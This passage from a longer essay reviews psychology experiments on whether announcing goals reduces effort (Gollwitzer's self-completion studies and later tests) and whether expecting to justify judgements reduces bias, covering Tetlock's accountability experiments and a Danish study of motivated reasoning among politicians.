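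The measures have weaknesses too. In the first experiment, students had to write down their intentions again before reporting what they had done. Those who believed the original page had been thrown away could have remembered their intentions as closer to how they had actually spent the week, which would make them look more diligent. The second experiment avoids this problem, but the groups differed by only about four minutes. Time spent on a legal case also isn't quite the same as effort, since a quick student may have worked just as hard.

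The fourth experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognition. The students who shared their intentions also spent a few minutes talking and hearing about legal careers, which might make anyone feel more like a lawyer than looking at landscapes would. A better comparison group would have heard the other two students' plans without revealing their own. Also, no experiment measured both effort and the sense of being a jurist. Recognition was followed by less work in some students and by a stronger sense of being a jurist in others, so the researchers did not show that the stronger sense caused students to work less.

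These experiments are decent evidence that announcing a goal can reduce effort, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is. Small experiments reach statistical significance only when they find large effects, so the true effect is probably smaller than the estimates in the table.

### Replications and later tests

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication, successful or failed, of any of the four experiments. One could exist, because replications are easy to miss, and even the library behind FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, which pairs more than 4,400 findings with attempts to repeat them, is incomplete by its own account. But Byrka and colleagues, who include Gollwitzer, still cite only the 2009 paper when they say that expressing an intention can serve as a symbol. One paper with no known direct replication after 17 years is weak support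 for such a widely repeated claim.

The closest later test applied the same procedure to good deeds. In *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion*, Susewind and Walkowitz (2020) let 125 people choose between 5.10 euros for themselves and 4.90 euros plus a 2-euro donation to UNICEF. Nearly everyone donated. The experimenter recorded some people's choices in front of them, while others sealed theirs in an envelope. When later asked to help with number puzzles, people whose donation had been seen solved 21.5 on average, and the others solved 29.1. In an earlier experiment, 180 students endorsed ideas for improving university life. Among those who endorsed ideas that would help other people, students whose endorsements had been seen solved 6.7 puzzles, and the others solved 11.3. Both results only just reached the 5% significance threshold. They modestly support the theory, but giving money is an action,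 and someone who has acted has more reason to feel finished than someone who has only announced a plan.

*A green paradox* (Longoni, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2014) found that people recycled less after positive feedback on buying green products than after negative feedback. People who received no feedback came in between, so some of the difference may have come from criticised people trying harder. *Resolving Incompleteness on Social Media* (Sciara, Regalia and Gollwitzer, 2022) found that posting career symbols such as stethoscopes on Instagram removed signs of incompleteness, including irritation and impulsiveness, in medical students. This supports the first half of the theory, but the study did not show that the students then studied less, as the second half predicts.

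Concern for reputation is a rival explanation. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave less well after behaving well. Rotella, Jung and colleagues' *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* found, across 115 experiments with 21,770 people, that this tendency was stronger when someone was observing. Byrka and colleagues cite this as support for self-completion theory, in which symbols work only if other people notice them. But in an earlier version of the paper, Rotella, Jung and Chinn concluded that licensing is mostly about reputation, not self-image. One of Susewind and Walkowitz's results fits that reading quite well. Students who had endorsed self-serving ideas helped slightly more if the experimenter had seen their choices, as people might if they wanted to repair a bad impression, although the difference fell just short of significance.

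The two explanations make different predictions about whether later scrutiny keeps effort up. A law student who wants to look dedicated has a good reason to keep reading if the people she told will later find out whether she did. If she already feels like a lawyer, she may have less reason to read, no matter who is watching. Existing experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and the research on moral licensing may be too weak to help much. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* reports that two methods of correcting for missing studies reduced the average effect to d = −0.05 and d = 0.18.

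### The advice to keep goals secret

Derek Sivers popularized the advice to keep goals private in a three-minute TED talk in 2010, which had more than 6 million views by 2019. In a post on his website, *Announcing your plans makes you less motivated to accomplish them*, he wrote that tests since 1933 had shown that people who talk about their intentions are less likely to carry them out. The 1933 tests do not show this, because, as he describes them, they concerned people who announced the solution to a problem, not a plan to solve one.

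Sivers has since backed away from the strong version. In a note accompanying *Keep your goals to yourself* (2010), he writes that he spent perhaps five hours on the subject and that people took the talk "far too seriously". He adds that the studies concern only identity goals and do not apply to projects such as starting a company, where telling people can bring in help. The correction is fair, although someone who dreams of being an entrepreneur might well treat a company as an identity goal. Gollwitzer and colleagues suspected that the effect might extend to any goal people can reach in several ways, but their experiments didn't test that.

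The experiments tested something much narrower than the advice to keep goals private. No participant told friends or family about a goal and then tried to reach it over several months. In three of the four experiments, the audience was an experimenter who glanced at a sheet of paper, and the longest follow-up was a week. The intentions were mostly vague, and the students who changed their behaviour were training for a profession they badly wanted to join. These results don't show that a person trying to save 500 dollars or walk 10,000 steps a day should keep quiet about it.

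Howard Klein, who led the research on audience status in *When goals are known*, has argued that people usually gain by sharing a goal with someone whose opinion they value. Ohio State University's *Share your goals* (2019) describes one of his experiments, in which 171 students set a target for how many times they could move an on-screen slider to the number 50. A laboratory assistant checked some students' goals. For some of these students he wore a suit and introduced himself as a doctoral-level expert, and for others he dressed casually and presented himself as a part-time worker from a community college. Students performed better when the apparent expert had seen their goal, but those who showed it to the apparent part-time worker did no better than students who showed it to nobody.

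This is good evidence against a general rule of secrecy, but it isn't a failed replication of the 2009 experiments. Self-completion theory predicts no harm from announcing a goal to move sliders, because few people want that as part of their identity. A longer study of 292 students used semester grade goals, which are closer to an identity that students might care about. But all of the students shared their goals, so the study compares audiences and can't show whether telling someone was better than telling nobody.

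### What could reconcile the findings

Of the differences, the kind of goal has the most direct support. In the third experiment, being noticed had an effect only on students who wanted to be clinical psychologists, and perhaps only on the most committed of them. But the researchers could not randomly assign career ambitions, and the groups were very small. Many of the public goals in the larger literature were work targets or mental tasks that an experimenter had set, and few participants would have felt closer to an identity they valued just because someone knew about those goals.

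Later checking may matter at least as much. A colleague who hears that the analyst wants to be more rigorous might forget about it, but if she promises a report by June, the colleague can check in July whether it exists. In the second experiment, the person who had noticed a student's intention also handed over the law cases, and recognition still seemed to reduce effort. So an observer who could notice whether the student followed through may not be enough. The student may have to expect that someone will compare what she said with what she did, and nothing in the procedure suggested that anyone would.

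Gollwitzer and colleagues suggested that people might escape the effect by choosing a more powerful audience, or by naming a frequency or standard that the audience could check. A commenter in the online discussion *Don't count your chickens* similarly predicted that announcing a goal would do more harm when it is easy to fudge, like eating less, than when everyone can see whether it was met, like going back to college. Both ideas are plausible. Klein's experiments tested audience status, though not with the identity goals and barely interested audience of the 2009 experiments. Neither the 2009 experiments nor the later self-completion studies described here varied whether an identity-related intention could be checked, or whether anyone would check it.

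The wording of an announcement could matter too. Gollwitzer and colleagues expected "I want to write a paper to become a great scientist" to do less harm than "I intend to write a paper, as is done by great scientists", because the first expresses commitment to the goal, while the second implies that the speaker is already partway there. They also suggested attaching a plan to the intention, such as opening a law journal straight after breakfast, so that the situation prompts the action however close to the goal the person feels. They tested neither suggestion on intentions that other people had noticed.

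A fairly simple experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit people who are strongly committed to a profession, have them each write down the same specific intention, and randomly assign both whether someone reads it and whether they expect to report their progress later. If self-completion theory is right and checking can overcome the effect, having the intention read should reduce effort among people who don't expect to report, and do little harm or even help among those who do. The experiment would have to be much larger than the original ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, half the size of the one in the first experiment, it would need about 175 people in each of its four groups. The first experiment had two groups of about 25.

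## Does expecting to explain a judgement make it less biased?

The analyst's colleagues wanted a fair report as well as a punctual one, and they hoped planning to question her would help. Experiments since the 1980s partly support this. People who expect to explain a judgement tend to spend longer on it, and in several experiments they avoided errors that come from settling on an answer too quickly. In other experiments, the extra thought made their judgements worse. Whether it helps seems to depend on when people learn they will have to explain themselves, whether they know what the questioner believes, and whether more thought can fix the error at all.

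### Three early experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He tested whether biases that other researchers had found in people who answered anonymously also appeared in people who expected to justify their answers.

In a 1983 experiment, participants read the evidence in a murder case and judged the defendant's guilt. People often give too much weight to whatever they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. They judge the defendant more harshly when the incriminating evidence comes before the exonerating evidence than when the order is reversed. According to Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, participants who expected to justify their verdict showed no primacy effect and remembered the evidence better.

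In 1985, Tetlock studied the tendency to blame people's character for behaviour that circumstances forced on them. Researchers usually test for this by asking people to read an essay and estimate what its writer really thinks. Readers tend to conclude that the writer believes the essay's position, even when they know the writer had to argue for it. Tetlock found that readers who expected to explain their judgement took more notice of the pressure on the writer and made less of this error.

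Tetlock and Kim (1987) asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test and to rate their confidence in each prediction. People are usually overconfident in tasks like this, and might feel 90% sure of a set of answers but get only 70% right. Accountable participants made more accurate predictions, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, which seemed to explain at least part of both improvements. This is probably the most persuasive of the early experiments because its predictions had right answers, whereas a reader in the murder case could ignore the order of the evidence and still reach the wrong verdict.

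In the murder case, the benefit appeared only when people knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 essay by Tetlock. This is probably because early facts affect how people understand later ones. A reader who decides on the first page that the defendant is guilty may take an ambiguous alibi for a lie and later remember it as one. If she then learns that she must defend her verdict, she will be relying on a biased reading of the evidence, however carefully she thinks.

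This result also counts against the suspicion that accountable people just give safer answers. Participants who learned afterwards that they would have to justify their verdicts had the same reason to give safe answers, and they still showed the bias. The result suggests that the analyst's colleagues should tell her in March about the questions, because by June she may have read all her data in light of whatever she found first.

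### Conforming, self-criticism and defending a stand

Tetlock also wanted to explain why accountability sometimes seemed to make people more thoughtful and at other times made them conformist or defensive. He proposed that people generally prefer the easiest way of coping. If they know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, they move towards the audience's view. If they don't know what it thinks, they try to anticipate objections from any side. If they have already taken a position, they look for reasons why it was right.

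Tetlock and colleagues tested all three predictions in a single 1989 experiment. They randomly assigned 325 people to eight groups of about 40. Everyone gave opinions on affirmative action quotas, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on new nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. A quarter were anonymous, and the rest expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. Some knew nothing about that person's politics, while others learned that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

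The experiment also varied the order of two tasks. Half the participants in each condition spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on the issues and then rated the policies on scales such as unfair to fair. The other half rated the policies first, so they had already taken a stand when they wrote down their thoughts. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before either task.

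Two coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many perspectives a writer recognises and how well the writer connects them. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment was barbaric and that civilised societies do not kill scored 1. Another, who felt that some crimes deserved death but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3 for recognising two considerations without working out how they fit together. A third scored 5 for tracing the disagreement to the different viewpoints of victims and criminals, then supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was certain. Nobody scored 7. The score depends on the structure of the reasoning and not on its conclusion, so opponents of the death penalty could score as high as supporters.

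The table shows the average complexity of people's thoughts and how liberal their stated opinions were, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
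| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting to talk to a liberal gave more liberal opinions than the anonymous group, by about 0.7 points, and those expecting a conservative gave more conservative ones, by about 0.4. Tetlock predicted this conformity, but it didn't work quite as he expected. If people shifted automatically to avoid effort, those who rated the policies straight away should have shifted too, and they did not reliably do so. The researchers concluded that people had prepared for the conversation by imagining how the other person thought, and had partly persuaded themselves. The lists of thoughts fit this explanation, since people expecting a liberal wrote down more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than the anonymous group.

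Pre-emptive self-criticism appeared where the model predicted it, among people who did not know the audience's views and wrote their thoughts before taking a stand. They averaged 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 in the anonymous group. The difference is large in standardised terms (d of about 0.9) but less impressive in absolute terms, because a score of 2 means that a text hints at a second perspective, perhaps by qualifying a claim, without clearly stating it. With accountability, the average participant in this condition was still some way short of writing "I'm worried about executing innocent people, but some crimes seem to deserve it."

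When people took a stand first, the same unknown audience had the opposite effect. The complexity of their thoughts averaged 1.39, against 1.64 for anonymous people who had also taken a stand first. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, which means using one's thinking to justify a position already taken. The results for the known audiences point the same way, although for the conservative one the difference is significant only in a one-tailed test. Anonymous participants wrote equally complex thoughts whether they took a stand before or after writing them. People became more one-sided only when they had committed to an answer and also expected to defend it. The analyst will be in that position if she announces her conclusion before she has finished thinking.

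The evidence for bolstering is a little weaker than it looks. People who rated the policies first may have considered several perspectives before choosing an answer, then prepared for the conversation by using the writing task to list arguments for the side they chose. The experiment shows that people's thoughts became simpler after they took a stand, but not that they put less thought into choosing it.

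The participants' politics may also have affected the complexity scores. They wrote 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and the conservative thoughts often qualified a liberal view, which by definition raises the score. People expecting a conservative audience listed a more mixed set of thoughts than the anonymous group did, and about as mixed a set as people facing an unknown audience. They may have been criticising their own views, or just adding a few conservative points that the other person would like.

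More fundamentally, political opinions have no agreed right answer, so this experiment can't show that more complex thinkers were less biased. A person who sees only one side of an issue can be right about it. Complex thinking is a reasonable sign that someone has taken objections seriously, but evidence linking it to accuracy has to come from experiments like the one on personality tests.

Even so, the results suggest that a manager who wants the analyst to think independently should probably keep his opinion to himself until she has reached her own view. Psych Safety describes a similar proposal, the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy", which Tetlock considered worth investigating. Advocates from different parts of an organisation debate a decision in front of its leaders, who do not reveal their own opinions. Accountability may not be entirely unpleasant for the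 analyst. In the 1989 experiment, accountable people felt more nervous and uncomfortable than anonymous people, but they also liked the experiment more and had more fun.

### Why more thought can make a prediction worse

Considering more information helps only if the information is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with the dilution effect, a bias in which irrelevant facts weaken the conclusions people draw from relevant ones.

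Suppose you have to predict a student's grades, and you know only that he studies 31 hours a week. You would probably predict good grades. You then learn that he plays tennis or racquetball a few times a month, describes himself as cheerful and has never dated anyone for longer than two months. These facts have little to do with grades, so they shouldn't change your prediction. But in earlier experiments, people who received facts like these made much less extreme predictions. The usual explanation is that people judge by how closely the student resembles their picture of someone with excellent grades, and the irrelevant facts weaken that resemblance.

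Tetlock and Boettger gave this task to 160 students. Half expected a recorded interview about how they had used the information, and the other half expected to remain anonymous. All of them knew that the average grade at their university, Berkeley, was about 3.0, and that they should predict 3.0 if they found nothing useful. Each participant read that the student whose grade they were predicting studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some learned only this, while others also read irrelevant facts, facts pointing to the same conclusion as the study hours, or facts pointing to the opposite one. The researchers used only irrelevant facts that at least 80% of a separate group had rated worthless for predicting grades.

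The predictions for the hard-working student and the lazy one were almost mirror images, so the researchers combined them. The table shows how far people's predictions were from 3.0 on average.

| Information about the student | Anonymous | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours studied only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours plus facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
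| Hours plus facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

For the student who studied 31 hours, this means an anonymous person would typically have predicted about 3.58 from the hours alone and 3.32 after reading the irrelevant facts. An accountable person would have gone from 3.62 to 3.11, which is close to ignoring the hours. The irrelevant facts removed about 45% of the adjustment for studying among anonymous people and 82% among accountable people.

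Accountable people did work harder. When they had information beyond the student's study hours, their impressions of the student scored about 0.6 points higher for integrative complexity. But they spent much of this effort reading meaning into irrelevant facts. One inferred from the student's short relationships that he was emotionally unstable, and another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial. A third took playing sport occasionally as a sign of energy, and therefore of better grades.

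They also moderated their predictions almost as much for irrelevant facts as for facts that pointed the other way. The contrast was clearer in another task, where the same students estimated how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser. On an 11-point scale, anonymous students' estimates were 1.45 points from the middle when they had read irrelevant facts and only 0.15 points away when they had read contradictory ones. For accountable students, the figures were 0.45 and 0.25. Expecting an interview led students to use whatever information they were given, but did not make them better at judging which of it was worth using.

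Each of these averages comes from just 20 people, and the same students did both tasks, so the agreement between the tasks isn't an independent replication. The difference in dilution between accountable and anonymous people was statistically significant in both tasks, but not by a wide margin, so the results are better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

It is also debatable whether the students were making a mistake. In ordinary conversation, people rarely mention irrelevant facts. A student who reads about someone's tennis may reasonably assume that the researcher included it for a reason, particularly if the researcher is about to interview her. The instructions did say that the information might not be useful, which weakens this defence but doesn't remove it. Tetlock and Boettger raised the problem themselves, and suspected that the effect would disappear if the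 extra facts were absurd enough, such as news of methane storms on Jupiter. In an office, though, colleagues do circulate irrelevant material, and an analyst who assumes that every page in her file must matter would be wrong, even if the same assumption is reasonable in conversation.

Accountability can also push people towards the option that is easiest to defend. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson found that consumers who expected to justify their choices were more drawn to options with an obvious argument in their favour, such as a compromise between two extremes. Choosing a mid-priced camera with average features is easy to justify, even if the buyer would have been happier with the cheaper one.

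### When scrutiny should help

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the conflicting findings and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. They also need to believe that the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if the audience is interested in how they reached the judgement, and not just in the result. Few real arrangements meet all these conditions. A manager's preferences are usually easy to guess, and a new employee may doubt that anyone asking hard questions has a legitimate reason.

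Kunda's point that greater care does not correct every bias also applies to accountability. Lerner and Tetlock expected accountability to reduce biases that come from inattention or from ignoring relevant evidence that people could easily have used. They expected no benefit when avoiding a bias takes special training that people lack, such as knowing a rule for combining probabilities. They expected accountability to increase a bias when it comes from using information that people ought to ignore, or when the biased answer is the easiest to justify. This classification explains the experiments above quite well, but the reviewers already had those results when they drew it up, so new experiments are a better test.

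Accepting a default option may well be a bias that comes from low effort. In *Consumer Choice of Default Options*, 458 undergraduates took part in an online experiment about investing a pension, in which they could keep a default strategy or switch to one with a different level of risk. The default had no influence on the choices of students who felt highly accountable, whether or not they had received much information about it. Lerner and Tetlock's account predicts this result, since people can avoid this bias just by comparing the options.

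Impatience is harder to correct by thinking. Ličen and Slapničar (2022), in *Can process accountability mitigate myopic biases?*, asked 118 business students in Slovenia to choose between money now and 40 euros later. The immediate amount started at 40 euros and fell by 2 euros at a time until the student preferred to wait. The researchers then calculated a discount rate, which shows how much extra a person requires for each month of waiting:

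k = (A ÷ V − 1) ÷ D

Here A is the delayed amount, V is the immediate amount the student considers equally good, and D is the delay in months. Someone who values 40 euros in a month the same as 26 euros today has a rate of 40 ÷ 26 − 1, or about 54% a month. Few people would accept a loan at that rate, but they make choices that imply similar rates without noticing. The students also chose between a guaranteed amount and a 60% to 95% chance of winning 40 euros, which measured their aversion to risk in a similar way.

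All 118 students first chose anonymously and then chose again, this time writing a justification for a supervisor. For 63 of them, the justification was the only change. The other 55 also saw the discount rates implied by their earlier choices. Justification alone had no detectable effect. When the risky option had a 95% chance of paying, average risk aversion stayed at 1.40 on the researchers' transformed scale. Among students who saw their own rates, it fell from 1.08 to 0.89, and their discount rate for a one-month delay fell from 0.13 to 0.07 on a similar scale.

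The written justifications may explain why. Students who had not seen their rates mostly defended their existing preference, saying that they wanted the money soon or that a bird in the hand was worth two in the bush. Those who had seen their rates referred to returns and interest rates more often, although the researchers did not consider the answers suitable for a statistical comparison. The finding fits the idea that people need relevant information to benefit from thinking harder. Students who think harder about whether they want 26 euros today will not learn from this that they are demanding interest of 54% a month to wait.

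However, the experiment can't show that accountability contributed anything. No group saw their rates without having to justify their choices, so the information alone might explain the change. The students who received it also had lower average rates than the others from the start, for every delay and every level of risk. This makes comparing the two groups' second-round rates unreliable, so the stronger evidence is how much each group changed. Among students without the information, the rate for a one-month delay fell from 0.17 to 0.12. Rates varied so much between people that this fall could easily be chance, but it could also be a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

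A high discount rate is not always an error. One student explained that her circumstances made it much more valuable to have the money soon. If she needed to pay a bill that week, taking less money immediately could have been sensible, and scrutiny that led her to wait would not have helped her.

Earlier studies of risk are no more consistent. Ličen and Slapničar cite four in which accountability made cautious people more cautious and led risk-takers to take more risks, and another in which it reduced loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. They also describe two experiments in which people evaluated a business from a scorecard of performance measures. In the simpler experiment, people who had to justify their evaluations in writing made more use of measures they would otherwise have neglected. In the more complicated and realistic one, accountable people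 also used more of the measures, but their judgements became more biased.

### Different thinking or different answers?

Tetlock and Boettger designed their experiment partly to test whether accountability affects only what people are willing to say, and found quite strong evidence that it also changes how they use information. Without that change, accountability might make a meeting more civil but wouldn't improve anyone's judgement. If accountable people were just afraid of sounding extreme, they should have predicted grades close to the average whatever they had read. But their predictions were as extreme as everyone else's when they knew only the hours studied, and more extreme when they had additional reasons to expect very good or very bad grades. They became more moderate only when they had read something that seemed to justify it.

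Caution also doesn't easily explain the better memory for the murder evidence or the more accurate predictions of personality answers. A person who wants to look careful can say she is unsure, but she can't remember a fact she never took in.

The evidence that more complex thinking caused these effects is weaker. In the grades task, accountable people who had read irrelevant facts made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.36 between being accountable and making an extreme prediction. Adjusting for the complexity of their thoughts weakened the correlation to −0.21, so complexity may explain some of the effect but leaves a fair amount unexplained. People may also have settled on a moderate prediction first and then written down thoughts to match.

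Conformity seems to change both what people think and what they say. In the 1989 experiment, the thoughts participants listed, supposedly in private, moved towards the views of the known audience, so they weren't just telling a liberal or a conservative what they wanted to hear. But after the researchers adjusted for those thoughts, participants' stated opinions were still somewhat closer to the audience's. Participants may have said things they did not quite believe, or the lists may have missed some of their thoughts. Researchers could learn more by telling people that the conversation had been cancelled and asking for their opinions again. If the opinions reverted, that would suggest the change had mostly been for show.

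Professionals may be as prone to this as students. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) simulated a meeting about an advertisement with advertising agency employees. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever information was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An experienced employee usually has a good idea of what those people want, so she may find it easier to conform than a student who is about to meet a stranger.

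People can also sincerely change their answers without becoming any better at judging. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a forecaster who has to say which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons, and who is so worried about missing a real programme that he accepts many false alarms. If his superiors punish him for a false alarm, he will require stronger evidence and miss more real programmes, without getting better at reading the evidence. Researchers who counted only his false alarms would think that scrutiny had improved his judgement, so they need to count the programmes he missed as well.

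### What the wider literature shows

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) is the broadest review of the experiments. It covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, and reports that accountability has many desirable effects on how people decide and behave. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), the effect researchers found most often was that accountable people took longer to decide. Taking longer suggests effort, and people who never stop to think will probably miss objections. But people can also spend the extra time on irrelevant information, such as trying to work out what tennis reveals about someone's grades.

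Experimenters had also tested 26 times whether accountability improves the quality of decisions, but the review's method can't show how large any improvement was. Aleksovska and colleagues scored each test 1 for a positive effect, 0 for no effect and −1 for a negative one, then averaged the scores, so two positive results and one null result would give 0.67. This is a sensible way to map a large and varied literature, but it treats a trivial improvement the same as a dramatic one, and an experiment with 40 people the same as one with 4,000. It also counts a small experiment that fails to detect a real benefit as evidence of no effect. On the other hand, studies with weak results may be missing, which would make the literature look too favourable.

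An average across such different arrangements would be of limited use, because accountability eliminated the primacy effect but increased the dilution effect, and a small average benefit would describe neither result. The experiments are also unlike most working life, since about 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% of it used students.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a large, preregistered replication of any of the classic experiments (the murder case, the 1989 experiment on political opinions and the experiment on predicting grades). Tetlock did find a similar pattern twice. In another experiment in 1983, people who knew that their audience was liberal or conservative shifted towards its views without thinking in more complex ways, while people who didn't know its views did not shift and wrote more complex thoughts. The repeated pattern is reassuring,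 but a replication by an independent team would be a better check.

The nearest thing to a replication of Tetlock's murder case is a 2022 study of regulatory judgement, which adapted his 1983 work on complex thinking for professional regulators as well as students. Participants had to judge a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable regulators took longer, remembered the information more accurately and did not show a recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what one read last. This supports the idea that accountability makes people attend to all of the evidence. The study is not a direct replication, since Tetlock's participants had given too much weight to what they read first.

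The study's main findings were that accountability increased the time people took, improved their recall and reduced recency bias, but they don't include a gain in accuracy. The regulators were significantly more accurate than the students. Their training may explain this, although professionals and students differ in many other ways. An employer may therefore improve accuracy more by teaching people how to weigh evidence than by warning them that they will be questioned.

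## Does having to give reasons reduce motivated reasoning about politics?

Having to give reasons may make ordinary voters a little less biased about politics, but the evidence is weak. It may have the opposite effect on elected politicians. In a Danish experiment, asking politicians to justify their answers made them rely more on the views they already held.

Politics is a demanding test of accountability because it rarely offers the conditions in which accountability has worked best. Participants in Tetlock's murder case knew nothing about the defendant until they read the evidence. People who read about private care homes or immigration usually have a view already, and have often shared it with friends who agree. If they know how a questioner votes, they can also guess fairly well what she wants to hear. Expecting her questions could therefore lead them to conform to her views or bolster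 their own, as participants did in Tetlock's 1989 experiment. People can also lose friends or votes by changing their minds about politics, a risk they don't face when predicting a stranger's grades.

### Danish politicians and the public

Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, gave the same task to 889 Danish city councillors and 2,109 members of the public. Danish councils are responsible for schools and elder care, and the parties have argued for more than two decades about whether to contract out such services to private firms. Participants first answered three questions about which side they favoured. They then read satisfaction figures for two hypothetical suppliers of elder care and said which performed better. The figures were absolute numbers, so participants had to calculate the satisfaction rates, which were 83% for one supplier and about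 75% for the other.

Some participants knew the suppliers only as A and B, and their politics made little difference to their answers. Others learned that one supplier was municipal and the other private, with the better figures randomly assigned to one of them. These participants were much more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics.

Another group of participants also learned, before they saw the figures, that they would have to write an argument for their answer. They had to say what they would emphasise in a discussion to persuade someone who thought the other supplier performed best. The discussion was imaginary and the argument could be only three lines long, so this was a much milder form of accountability than the recorded conversations in Tetlock's experiments.

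The table shows the estimated chance of a correct answer for people whose views the figures most strongly contradicted and for people whose views the figures most strongly supported.

| Who answered | Had to justify the answer | Figures contradicted their views | Figures supported their views | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Public | Yes | 47% | 81% | 34 |
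| Politicians | No | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Politicians | Yes | 44% | 98% | 54 |

Among the public, the gap shrank almost entirely because people got better at reading unwelcome figures. But the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the analysis included only participants who had passed an attention check. When the researchers included the inattentive participants, the request had no significant effect on the public. Excluding them is reasonable, since people can't respond to an instruction they haven't read, but the evidence of a benefit is still only modest.

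Among politicians, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome figures grew, and this change was just significant (p of about 0.04). They did better with welcome figures and worse with unwelcome ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Stable accuracy is little reassurance about bias, since a councillor who always picks the private supplier will be right whenever that supplier is better. Politicians and the public also differed significantly in how they reacted.

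In a separate experiment, politicians spent longer on the evidence when they had to give reasons, so laziness doesn't explain their greater bias. The experiment had 718 councillors and 1,063 members of the public compare a public school with a private one by clicking on ten boxes of information. Councillors who had to justify their answer kept the boxes open for 29.3 seconds, compared with 24.3 for the others. For the public, the times were 16.5 and 14.4 seconds, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The request didn't lead people to open more boxes, but about three-quarters of them opened all ten anyway. The councillors may have used the extra time to find reasons to discount the information. However, Christensen and Moynihan measured effort and bias in different experiments, so they can't show that the politicians who tried harder were the ones who became more biased.

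### Why might politicians have reacted differently?

Christensen and Moynihan had expected the request to help both groups. They had not designed the experiments to explain a difference, but they used their data to check some possible reasons for it.

There is decent evidence that greater interest in politics does not explain why politicians reacted differently from the public. If it did, the most politically interested members of the public should have reacted like politicians, but they reacted least like them and accounted for most of the improvement among the public. However, plenty of people follow politics closely without having the temperament to stand for office.

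The job might also teach politicians to treat a request for reasons as the start of a debate, because they argue for a living and voters may punish them for changing position. The researchers compared councillors who had first won a seat a year earlier with those who had served for at least five years. Asking for reasons significantly increased bias among the 352 experienced councillors and had no detectable effect on the 226 newcomers. This doesn't establish that practice in arguing increases the bias, because the difference between the two groups is nowhere near significant and the estimate for newcomers is so imprecise that the true effect on them could have been just as large. Elections may also filter out poor debaters, so the veterans could be better at defending a position without having learned it on the council.

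In their written arguments, experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when these suited them, and more often brought up something else, such as fairness or the education of the staff, when they didn't. Newcomers and members of the public changed their arguments much less. Christensen and Moynihan cite an earlier study that found something similar. Liberal politicians usually ranked academic results below pupils' well-being, but they reversed this ranking when they saw evidence that public schools had the better academic results. Kunda's theory would predict this, since each ranking sounds reasonable on its own.

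Some councillors may have known which supplier had the better figures but picked the one they would rather defend, since they could see the request for an argument while choosing an answer. The researchers did not test this possibility. They also could not separate the effect of practice in arguing from fear of looking inconsistent or the effect of having campaigned on the issue. An experiment could separate some of these by asking experienced politicians about an issue on which they have never taken a position. If practice in arguing is enough to cause the bias, the bias should appear there too, provided the politicians have some preference to defend.

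Thinking harder probably doesn't increase bias by itself. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with beliefs closer to those of an unbiased reasoner. Politicians also sometimes respond well to scrutiny. In an experiment that Christensen and Moynihan cite, some US state legislators received letters warning that false statements could damage their reputations and lose them votes. They were then less likely to receive a poor rating from fact-checkers. The letters may have helped because a clever argument can't win over a fact-checker, unlike a political opponent. However, the ratings measured what legislators said in public, not what they believed.

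### A request to be even-handed

An earlier American experiment had a more encouraging result. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, asked people whether they supported an energy law. Some saw no endorsement, while others learned that the law was backed by their own party, the other party, both parties, or some members of each. The researchers also asked some participants to be even-handed and told them they would have to justify their view, encouraged others to think as partisans, and gave the rest neither instruction. Combining the five endorsement versions with these three conditions made fifteen groups.

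The party endorsements had less influence on people who had to be even-handed and justify their view. Encouraging partisan thinking made a significant difference in only one of five comparisons with giving no instruction. This might mean that people think as partisans without encouragement, or that the encouragement was weak.

The experiment cannot show that expecting to justify their views changed participants' responses, because everyone who expected to do so was also asked to be even-handed. Participants who hear that request also know what the researchers hope to see, and may report more moderate opinions than they hold. Separating the two effects would require one group that is only asked to be even-handed and another that only expects to justify its views.

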